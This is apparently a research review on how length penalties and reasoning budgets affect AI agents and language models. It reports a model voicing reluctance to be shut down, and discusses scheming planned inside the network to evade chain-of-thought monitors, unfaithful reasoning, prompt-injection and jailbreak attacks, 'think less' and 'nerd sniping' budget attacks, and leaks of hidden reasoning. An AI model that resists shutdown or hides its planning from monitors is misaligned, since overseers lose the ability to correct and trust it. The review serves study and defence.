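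The two studies disagree mostly because they define faithfulness differently. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". By that test, a model counts as faithful even if it writes that the professor prefers B but that it must think for itself, and then chooses B because of the hint. The later researchers used a language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer. When they applied this stricter definition to the models from the earlier study, faithfulness rose with the penalty, whereas a keyword search roughly reproduced the earlier result. Shorter reasoning has less room for passing mentions, which may explain why the keyword measure fell.

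The stricter definition is better for oversight because a monitor needs to know why the model chose its answer. For Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers accounted for the shorter reasoning. The penalised model was also more likely to admit afterwards that it had relied on the hint. The researchers couldn't explain this effect, and they tested only small models. Moving the hint within the question also changed the keyword results considerably. A model that admits to following a professor's hint, which nobody has penalised it for using, might still hide a plan that would lead its developers to retrain it.

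### Unwritten reasoning is free

A length penalty applies to tokens, but a language model also computes inside the network before it produces each one. Carlsmith's ten steps of scheming would take place there. The network runs through all its layers for every token, whatever it computes, so a length penalty does not penalise those steps. It penalises scheming only if the model writes it down, which gives a scheming model a reason to keep its planning inside the network.

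This creates a conflict between two of Carlsmith's suggestions for discouraging scheming: putting models under more time pressure and making them plan in writing that people can read. A length penalty increases the pressure on written reasoning, but it also favours planning that isn't written down.

How much this matters depends on how much a model can work out without writing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor them are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on those tests, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For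 earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). These findings don't show that length penalties caused the change. But a model that needs less written reasoning can cut more of it to avoid a penalty, and ten steps of scheming would add little to the reasoning it already does without writing.

Developers could instead limit the computation inside the network without limiting written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. It also finds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasons less, although the smaller model uses more computation to reach an answer. A smaller network can do less between one token and the next, so it has to do more of its work in writing. The extra computation cancels some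 of the savings that lead developers to use length penalties.

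## How others can exploit an agent that saves attention

So far, most of the harm from overlooked facts has been accidental. But if the hospital robot seldom checks badges, a thief who knows this can order it to carry medicines out of the building. How much the thief can take depends partly on whether the robot allowed for thieves when it decided how often to check.

### Certain losses and tolerated losses

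Philosophers often call an agent exploitable if it would accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Suppose the robot prefers charging point A to B, B to C and C to A, and will give up a little reward for each switch it likes. Someone who controls the charging points can use a *money pump*, leading the robot from A to C, then to B and back to A. The robot ends where it began, having given up reward three times.

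Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts the argument that sophisticated AI systems will avoid money pumps and therefore behave as if they maximised expected utility. The argument relies on four conditions that an agent's preferences should meet, but nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate one of them, continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This is odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Avoiding every money pump may not be worthwhile either. Keeping detailed preferences consistent takes a lot of computation, and an opponent can exploit an inconsistency only if they know about it, want to use it and can carry out the trades. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets.

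Bales also points out that people usually exploit each other by means other than money pumps. Fraudsters supply false information, and some investors understand the market better than others. The corridor robot maximises reward minus a penalty for information, so its preferences are consistent and a money pump wouldn't work on it. It is still exploitable in this broader sense, because it accepts a steady loss wherever the penalty for looking would be larger.

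### An opponent in the corridor

Suppose an opponent can place hazards in the corridor and wants the robot to run into as many as possible. The payoffs are the same as before (1 for a safe trip, −10 for a hazardous one). The robot never looks when the hazard rate is below a certain threshold, and its accident rate peaks at that threshold, so the opponent does best by staying just under it. At λ = 5, the threshold is 2.8% and the robot loses about 0.28 per trip compared with one that could see every hazard without effort. At λ = 1, the threshold is 0.003% and the loss is about 0.0003.

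The robot at λ = 1 gets this protection and still earns nearly 1 per trip, compared with 0.70 for the robot at λ = 5. It doesn't look either when hazards are this rare, but it would start looking if the opponent added more.

While the robot's beliefs are right, the opponent can cause it only a limited loss. The robot could always learn everything about the corridor for a penalty of λ times the entropy, so it never tolerates a loss greater than that. At λ = 5 and a hazard rate of 2.8%, that penalty would be 0.63 per trip, well above the 0.28 that the robot loses. The robot can also stop at every corridor and earn nothing, so an opponent can't push its average below zero.

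These limits no longer hold for each trip when the robot's beliefs lag behind the facts. Suppose the robot estimates the hazard rate from all its past trips, and the first 1,000 were clear. The opponent then blocks every trip. The robot runs into 29 hazards in a row before its estimate passes 2.8% and it begins to look. After 10,000 clear trips, it would run into 284. Averaged over all its trips, the loss is still about 0.28 per trip, but the opponent chooses when the hazards occur and could choose the week when the robot is carrying blood for surgery.

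An opponent who wants to keep the robot out of the corridor can do more lasting damage by placing hazards until the robot's estimate passes 20% and the robot stops every time. The robot then no longer gets any evidence about the corridor, so even if the opponent removes all the hazards, the robot loses 1 on every trip from then on.

### Hidden prices

Whether people expect to be exploited matters in markets too. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) imagine a Hilton hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think about extras when they book later spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing to provide. Competition then drives the advertised price down to $80.

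A rival called Transparent could warn guests about these charges and offer a room for $100 with free extras. But a guest who heeds the warning does better to book at Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. Transparent wins no customers by warning them, so it has no reason to. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It may help explain why only 3% of printer owners in one survey said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

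Hotels don't necessarily gain from their guests' inattention. If three-quarters of Hilton's guests overlook the extras, Hilton breaks even by charging $85 for the room. Inattentive guests pay $105 including extras, while attentive guests pay $85 and put up with $10 of inconvenience to avoid them. Part of what the inattentive guests lose subsidises the attentive ones, and the rest is wasted on that inconvenience.

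Hiding a price works only on people who don't think about the price. Someone who doesn't know it but reasons correctly will suspect that the firm hides it because it is high. If all customers reasoned this way, firms would reveal their prices. A robot that skips badge checks after weighing the odds is like these customers, because it has already allowed for some forged badges. An agent that skips checks only because its training discouraged them may be more like the guest who never thinks about parking.

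### Persuading someone who won't read everything

A sender can exploit a receiver's inattention without hiding anything. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) models a sender who decides what to disclose and a receiver who then decides how closely to read it. The receiver's effort is proportional to the mutual information between the message and what the receiver takes in, so keeping track of irrelevant detail takes effort too. A sender who only wants to make a sale does best with detailed messages that lead the receiver into mistakes. For example, an online shop might list a product's faults among a long series of specifications.

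A sender who wants the receiver to decide well should often simplify. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that the sender does best by giving a definite recommendation where the stakes are greatest and the right choice is clear, and full information about the cases in between. The receiver then gives more attention to the cases that need it. This works when greater attention takes more effort. If the receiver instead has a fixed capacity for attention, a well-meaning sender can safely disclose everything. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) similarly find that full information is always best only when the decision depends on a single issue. With several issues, withholding information about one can direct attention to another.

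Inattention can also benefit the receiver. In one case that Bloedel and Segal consider, a seller who would say little to a fully attentive customer has to give an inattentive one more information to attract their attention.

Accurate information can make an inattentive person's decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies free advice from an AI to someone who can then investigate further with some effort. In one example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment is worth 1 to the 30% who are at low risk, −3 to the 60% whom it would harm, and 3 to the 10% who are severely ill. At λ = 1, a doctor without advice investigates enough to treat 86% of the severely ill patients and 44% of those at low risk, and the average benefit is 0.36 per patient.

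Now suppose the AI identifies every severely ill patient correctly. The doctor treats them all, but investigating the other, low-risk patients is no longer worth the effort, so they go untreated. The average benefit falls to 0.30. The doctor is still better off, because the attention saved is worth more than the benefit lost, but the patients are worse off on average. Someone could therefore stop the doctor from investigating by telling the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that truthful information can't lower the average benefit when there are only two possible states, so an honest tip about whether the corridor is blocked never lowers the robot's average reward.

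### Bargaining with an inattentive buyer

A little inattention can help a buyer in bargaining. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, Ravid (2020) considers a seller who knows a product's quality and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A fully attentive buyer would accept any price up to the product's value, so the seller could charge the full value and leave the buyer with no gain from the trade. An inattentive buyer responds less predictably. If a higher price makes rejection more likely, the seller has a reason to ask for less.

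When attention takes little effort, the buyer overpays for low-quality products and underpays for high-quality ones, but gains overall. When it takes a lot of effort, no trade takes place and both sides lose. *Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2018) studies a version with repeated offers, in which the buyer keeps a significant gain even as the effort shrinks towards zero. Telling the buyer the product's quality reduces that gain and makes the bargaining less efficient. So giving a purchasing agent product information could leave it with worse deals, at least against a seller with this much bargaining power.

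### A manager who overlooks effort

These models are simple enough to solve on paper. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* uses reinforcement learning for a more complicated case, in which a simulated manager repeatedly sets wages for four workers. The manager wants to pay more able workers more but can't see their ability. Seeing everyone's hours and the team's total output takes no attention, but observing each worker's output or effort takes attention. Effort raises a worker's output just as ability does, so a less able worker can pass for a more able one by trying harder.

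The experimenters raised the two attention costs separately, with opposite results:

| What became costlier to observe | Workers' response | Manager's profit | Workers' average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual output | Less able workers gained and the ablest lost | Fell | Rose |
| Individual effort | All worked harder for about the same wages | Rose | Fell |

When individual output was costly to observe, the manager couldn't easily tell which workers were able. It paid them more similar wages, which were higher on average, apparently because underpaying an able worker was a worse mistake than overpaying a less able one. The less able workers benefited from the manager's ignorance without doing anything.

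When effort was costly to observe, each worker had a reason to work harder to look capable. Because they all did this, the manager could still rank them by output, and wages hardly changed. The workers' attempts to exploit the manager mostly cancelled out, and the manager kept the extra output. This effect disappeared when individual output was also costly to observe.

The manager would therefore gain from a firm policy of ignoring effort, but in any one period it does better to look at effort. The workers in this simulation could influence the manager only by working. If they could have faked their output, the manager would probably have lost from ignoring effort too.

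### Does more search remove a blind spot?

The simplest remedy for a blind spot would be to give the agent more computation. Researchers have tested this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising positions. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

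Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the attacking program's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

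KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against the improved versions and also tried nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The table combines their results and those of Wang and colleagues with figures from two of the project's web pages, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

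| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defences | None | 100% |
| 2022, before the defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the defences | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 2022, before the defences | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, new attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
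| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

More search helped, but at first very slowly. Against the 2022 version, increasing search about 2,400-fold, to 10 million visits per move, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. The 72% figure comes from just 50 games, but that much search takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so this defence would be impractical anyway. The gain was probably small because the network also guides the search. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the network gives the dangerous lines such low values that the search rarely explores them.

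Search made much more difference to some later versions. Against the separate attacker in the last two rows, eight times as much search was nearly a complete defence. But the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so a designer can't assume search will be enough.

None of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood new attackers. Switching to a different network design, a vision transformer, didn't remove the weakness. Training the final attacker took only 26% of the computation used to train the nine-round defender, and training the separate attacker took less than 5%.

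KataGo's blind spot probably came from training against copies of itself, which seldom play this way. A penalty on computation didn't cause it. The experiments are therefore evidence about how to fix a blind spot, whatever its cause. If a training penalty has taught an agent to overlook something, removing the penalty and allowing more computation may not be enough to make the agent notice it.

### What the defences cost

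**Random checks** make it harder for an opponent to rely on the agent's inattention. Suppose the robot fully inspects one trip in ten, chosen at random, and the opponent gains 1 from each collision. The opponent then loses on average by placing hazards if it loses more than 9 each time the robot catches it. But at λ = 5 and a hazard rate of 2.8%, each inspection adds a penalty of 0.63 and prevents an average loss of only 0.28. A robot that decided trip by trip would never inspect, so the designer has to require the checks and keep them going even when they find nothing.

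Penalizing mutual information can hide this last burden, because the buyer in the model can then guard perfectly, without penalty, against bad offers that nobody makes. Ravid excludes such outcomes by requiring the buyer's behaviour to make sense even if the seller occasionally makes a mistake.

Checks may also have to be visible to the opponent. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023), one side repeatedly makes offers that the other sees only imperfectly. The responder can gain only if the proposer also sees the responder's reading of the offer. The responder also has to reject some offers, and more of them if its readings are noisier. For the robot, this suggests showing people the results of its badge checks and accepting that a poor badge reader will lead it to refuse some honest orders.

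**Updating beliefs faster** shortens the period in which an opponent can exploit an out-of-date estimate. If the robot counted only its last 100 trips, it would run into 3 hazards before starting to look, instead of 29. But chance would sometimes make it look unnecessarily. If hazards occurred at random on 1% of trips, about 8% of 100-trip runs would contain 3 or more. The robot would also have to inspect an abandoned corridor occasionally to discover that it is clear again, even when, by the robot's estimate, inspecting it isn't worthwhile.

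Scaling attention to the stakes protects the agent from severe losses but can leave it open to small ones. At λ = 5, an opponent who stays just under the robot's threshold can take 0.07 per trip with hazards that each cause a loss of 20, 0.28 with hazards that cause a loss of 10, and 0.48 with hazards that cause a loss of 5. A thief would do better against this robot by stealing a few pills at a time than by emptying the medicine store. Under the cost function of Pomatto and colleagues, the opponent takes about 0.28 per trip whether each hazard causes a loss of 10 or 100.

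A designer can also make the robot generally more attentive, but whether this is worthwhile depends on where the hazards come from. Suppose each nat of attention actually uses resources worth 5. If hazards occur by accident on 2.8% of trips, a robot designed to act as if λ were 1 would earn 0.26 more per trip but use attention worth 0.49. If the hazards were instead placed by an opponent who knew how the robot worked, the opponent would place them on only about 0.003% of trips, and the robot would gain about 0.30 per trip without having to look.

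## What happens when language models are given less time to think

The hospital robot's designer has to decide how attentive it will be before knowing whether anyone will try to trick it. Whoever runs a language model can instead set its thinking time for each request, allowing 100 tokens of reasoning on one and 16,000 on the next. Experiments that vary this limit isolate the effect of thinking time better than experiments with length penalties, because the model itself stays the same.

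### Ways to cut reasoning short

A user can ask for less effort, software can stop the reasoning at a token limit and prompt the model for an answer, or a developer can switch off written reasoning. The method used can affect accuracy. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on simple tasks such as adding up lists of numbers. When they cut reasoning models off at 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 72% to 44%. But GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models were no more accurate at the high effort setting than at the low one. The comparison is loose because these are different models, but the interrupted models may not have reached an answer before the cutoff.

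### Following a clear rule under attack

The best evidence that less thinking is dangerous comes from an OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, maths problems along with a passage they were told to ignore. An attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the passage with worked examples that all gave the attacker's answer. Adding more examples made the attack more successful, but its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, regardless of the number of examples. The same thing happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions on a web page that the model had to read. The researchers hadn't trained the models to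 resist any of these attacks.

Very short reasoning sometimes protected the models too. When the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed at the lowest level of thinking, succeeded more often at slightly higher levels, and then succeeded less often as thinking increased further. Zaremba and colleagues believe that models at the lowest level couldn't reason for long enough to do what the attacker wanted. An agent can be too limited to be misled, but this protection is of little use to people who need the agent to do the arithmetic.

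Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They limited the reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens, and prolonged it when a model would have stopped early. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions hidden in documents, up from 35% with the shortest. It also protected a secret in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. The prompts told the models explicitly what not to do, and Wu and colleagues think that longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to recognise and apply those directions.

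Thinking time helps less with reading an input correctly, which a model must do before it can apply a rule to that input. Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using photographs altered slightly to make image models misclassify them. More reasoning improved its accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning they reported.

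McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles something the model saw in training. They used 200 altered photographs to test three related models, two of which had been trained on attacked images. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Training on attacked images | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
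|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But the largest and smallest gains differ by just nine photographs, so the table alone is weak support for their explanation.

Better support comes from a harder test, in which the attacker had full access to each model and altered an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. Adding a defensive instruction and repeating it five times raised the average number of steps needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for the least robust. This lengthened the prompt, not the model's reasoning, but McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern in InternVL 3.5, a model that reasons at length. Thousands of extra reasoning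 tokens made it significantly more robust only after the researchers had retrained the part that processes images. This suggests fixing a robot's smudged camera before giving the robot more time to think.

### Declining a harmful request

The results for refusing to help with a crime are quite different from those for following rules. Wu and colleagues found that their models' refusal rates barely changed between limits of 100 and 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit.

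Switching reasoning off can have a much larger effect. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, a set of requests written to disguise the harm.

| Model | Written reasoning | Harmful answers, StrongReject | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Competition maths solved |
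|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | On | 70.9% | 79.6% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | Off | 3.1% | 24.8% | 19.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 32.3% | 71.1% | 40.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 3.6% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | On | 53.7% | 66.8% | 56.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | Off | 0.5% | 14.5% | 21.1% |

The exact percentages depend on which language model judged the answers. In another of their tests, which used a different judge, the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning on gave harmful answers to 53% of the StrongReject requests, still far above 3.6%.

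Chen and colleagues also tested limits between full reasoning and none. On StrongReject, harmful answers became steadily rarer as the limit fell from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, harmful answers stayed common until the limit reached about 32 tokens, then dropped sharply. This may be why Wu and colleagues, whose lowest limit was 100 tokens, saw so little change.

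A model can also appear safer because it has become less competent. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, studied ways of reducing models' memory use, including one that discards most of a model's stored record of the text so far. With this method, the average harm rating of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers to one set of harmful requests fell from 2.9 to about 0.7, but the model's score on competition maths also fell, from 47% to 20%. Across their experiments, this kind of compression made refusals rarer and mostly produced failed attempts to comply, at which a more capable model with the same disposition would have succeeded.

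This probably doesn't explain most of what Chen and colleagues found. With reasoning off, their models still solved 70 to 78% of the problems in an easier maths test, so they could presumably have answered many of the harmful requests. More seriously, the comparison doesn't include harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open models 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, with reasoning on and off. Between 70 and 97% of the decisions to comply or refuse were the same either way. With reasoning on, three of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Switching reasoning off would therefore make the first three safer but less helpful, and GPT-OSS-20B more helpful but less safe.

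### Does the reasoning cause the harmful answer?

Reasoning might make a model less safe by letting it talk itself out of refusing. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "self-jailbreak" in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They gave models 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak and used a second language model to check whether the reasoning had identified the risk. For 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers, the reasoning had identified the risk first. In 57% of its self-jailbreaks, the model treated a warning as enough to justify answering. In another 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example by supposing the user might be a student.

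This shows the order in which things appeared on the page, not that one caused the other. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their models' internal activity at the first token of reasoning. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84 to 95% of the time. They also kept the first fifth of a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there several times. The continuations usually ended in the same decision. In about three-quarters of the cases where the reasoning seemed to switch decisions, the outcome was already at least 95% settled.

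On this evidence, a model that writes "this is dangerous, but the user may be a student" may often be justifying a decision it had already reached. Ri and colleagues' main tests didn't include DeepSeek-R1, though, so its reasoning could have more effect on its decisions. Chen and colleagues also found that whether a model reasons at all can change its answer a great deal, even if individual sentences of reasoning seldom do. Preparing to reason may put the model in a more compliant state before it has written anything.

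Developers can make a model's answers safer without giving up its reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained each model to decide whether to refuse a request before it starts reasoning, using the decisions the same model made with reasoning off. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave harmful answers to 3.4% of the StrongReject requests with its reasoning on, and still solved 46% of the competition problems. A version trained with two teacher models refused 11.4% of harmless requests, up from 4.0%. Mao and colleagues instead rewrote the faulty steps in a model's reasoning and trained it on the corrected versions. For Qwen3-32B, this cut the average success rate of attacks from 40% to 6%, while its average score on maths, science and coding tests fell by less than one point.

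### Training for safety at a chosen length

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models to give safe answers within a stated number of tokens. They started from two models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, that could already reason to a requested length. Each training prompt asked for a randomly chosen length of up to 4,000 tokens, and the reward depended on both how safe the answer was and how closely the model kept to that length.

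Balaji and colleagues then tested the models on 60 requests designed to get around safety training, with reasoning lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Longer reasoning made the answers safer, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. But Balaji's team never switched the reasoning off, so the two studies overlap only partly. With 60 requests, one changed answer moves a score by 1.7 percentage points. The team also used the same family of classifier for the training reward and for scoring the test, so the models could have learned some of its quirks.

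The study also compares two ways of saving computation. Storing a model's weights with less precision makes each token faster to produce, which leaves time for more tokens. With 8-bit weights, the model could reason for 2,048 tokens in 19 seconds, and it was about as safe as the original, which took 15 seconds for 1,024 tokens. With 4-bit weights, the model became much less safe. At 512 tokens, the share of safe answers fell from 40% to 10%. Designers working within a fixed limit on computation therefore can't assume that every way of meeting it is equally safe.

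### More time to go wrong

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse when there is no attacker and nothing to refuse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One task is to say how many fruits there are, given an apple, an orange and some irrelevant probabilities. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 almost always correctly answered "2", but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In its reasoning, it kept returning to the irrelevant probabilities and trying to use them.

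In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some experiments they asked the model for a particular amount. In others they let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. The second method produced some of the most dramatic results. When the counting question contained five distractions, for example, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its attempts got longer. But this method is less trustworthy, since a model that makes an early mistake may write more because it is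 confused, in which case stopping it sooner wouldn't have helped. When Gema and colleagues set the length themselves, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on this task hardly changed.

The researchers also gave models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that indicated acceptance fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%. Most of the other safety questionnaires showed flat or erratic trends.

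Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop and then questioned whether the reluctance was real. These answers are a poor guide to whether less thinking reduces power-seeking, because a statement about being switched off isn't an attempt to prevent it. The short denial could be the more accurate answer, or it could be a stock phrase that the model repeats when it has no room to say anything else. If it is a stock phrase, limiting the model's reasoning would remove the worrying statement but not its cause.

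### When others can see or use the reasoning

So far, the final answer is all that has counted. But some developers publish their models' reasoning, and then every extra token is another chance to reveal something. If each token has a probability p of giving away a secret, the chance that a chain of L tokens gives it away is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance that a secret appears somewhere in the text is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice, the risk varies between tokens, but adding text cannot lower the overall chance of revealing a secret.

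Wu and colleagues measured how quickly the risk grows by searching the models' reasoning, regardless of the final answer, for leaked secrets, signs of obeying planted instructions and harmful content. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of cases in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning stayed free of the planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%. The reasoning models' scores on harmful requests dropped by 20 to 40%.

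Some of these failures matter more than others. If a password appears in the model's reasoning, an attacker can copy it from there. But an attacker who plants an instruction in a document usually cares only about what the model finally does, so a model that considers the instruction at length and then ignores it has behaved correctly.

Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the danger. In a public contest, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that can use software tools while they reason pose a further risk, because their tool calls take effect before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools in their reasoning. One of Microsoft's Phi-4 models resisted 100% of attacks when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but about 87% when the limit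 was 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the experiment shows only what they would have tried to do.

### Attacks on the budget itself

If a model needs time to apply a rule, an attacker can try to reduce that time. In a study by Zaremba and colleagues, human testers found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which left it more vulnerable to other attacks. This attack, which they call "think less", worked well against o1-mini and much less well against the larger o1-preview. Monitoring software can help detect it by flagging any request that gets an unusually short chain of reasoning.

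An attacker could also make a model waste its thinking time. Zaremba and colleagues noticed that models sometimes got stuck in long, unproductive loops. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on cases of typical length. They suggest that an attacker could deliberately trigger these loops with a distracting puzzle, a tactic they call "nerd sniping". Their automated attacker sometimes happened to produce a distraction that worked. However, the longest cases may have been the hardest, so the comparison doesn't prove that wasted effort caused the failures.

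A strict token limit could make such an attack worse. A distracted model with no limit may eventually return to its instructions, but one with 1,000 tokens could use them all on the puzzle and have to answer without checking its instructions. These experiments didn't test the attack with a strict token limit. A developer could guard against this risk by having the model check its instructions first or by reserving some tokens for the check.

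### Why the results point in different directions

Differences in the task and in who could see the model's reasoning explain much of the disagreement. Longer reasoning helps a model obey a clear instruction that someone is trying to override. It has no consistent effect on whether a model declines a harmful request, and it adds risk when outsiders can read the reasoning or when the reasoning can trigger actions.

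Wu and colleagues provide the clearest support because they used the same models and token limits throughout. The trend changed when they varied only the task and the visibility of the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar contrast in o1. More thinking defeated attacks on unambiguous rules, but an automated attacker that could reword harmful requests kept succeeding within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. The rewording often removed any sign of bad intent and left a question with legitimate uses, such as how to keep one's internet searches private. The rules leave open whether the model should refuse such questions, and more reasoning can't resolve that.

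The fruit-counting task seems to be an exception, since the question has a clear answer and longer reasoning still did harm. But that prompt didn't indicate which sentences to ignore. Zaremba and colleagues marked the untrustworthy passage in their prompts, so a model that reread its instructions would learn how to treat that passage.

Other results fit less well. Longer reasoning made o1 better at resisting 35 well-known tricks for getting around its safety training. It also made o1-preview better at resisting human testers. Forty testers tried to get the model to produce content that breaks OpenAI's policies at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they were testing. The researchers then tried successful attacks from each level on the other levels.

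| Level of thinking | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level doubled the testers' work, though it didn't stop them.

Training may account for these exceptions. In one example from Zaremba and colleagues, o1's reasoning begins with a reminder that its answer must comply with OpenAI's policies. Balaji and colleagues rewarded their models for reaching safe answers after reasoning of many different lengths, and those models also became safer when they reasoned longer. The DeepSeek models that Chen and colleagues tested gave far more harmful answers when they reasoned, until they were trained to decide whether to refuse before reasoning. If this explanation is right, extra time helps a model refuse only when training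 has taught it to use that time to apply a rule. But the explanation came after the results, and nobody has tested it by giving the same model both kinds of training.

None of these experiments covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the latest Claude models, so it is also uncertain how far the results apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The 2026 studies confirm that thinking does not reliably help models handle harmful requests, but they used small open models. A token limit may also restrict newer models less, since they can work out more without writing it down. A developer who offers several effort settings would need to test each on attacks, harmful requests and harmless requests.
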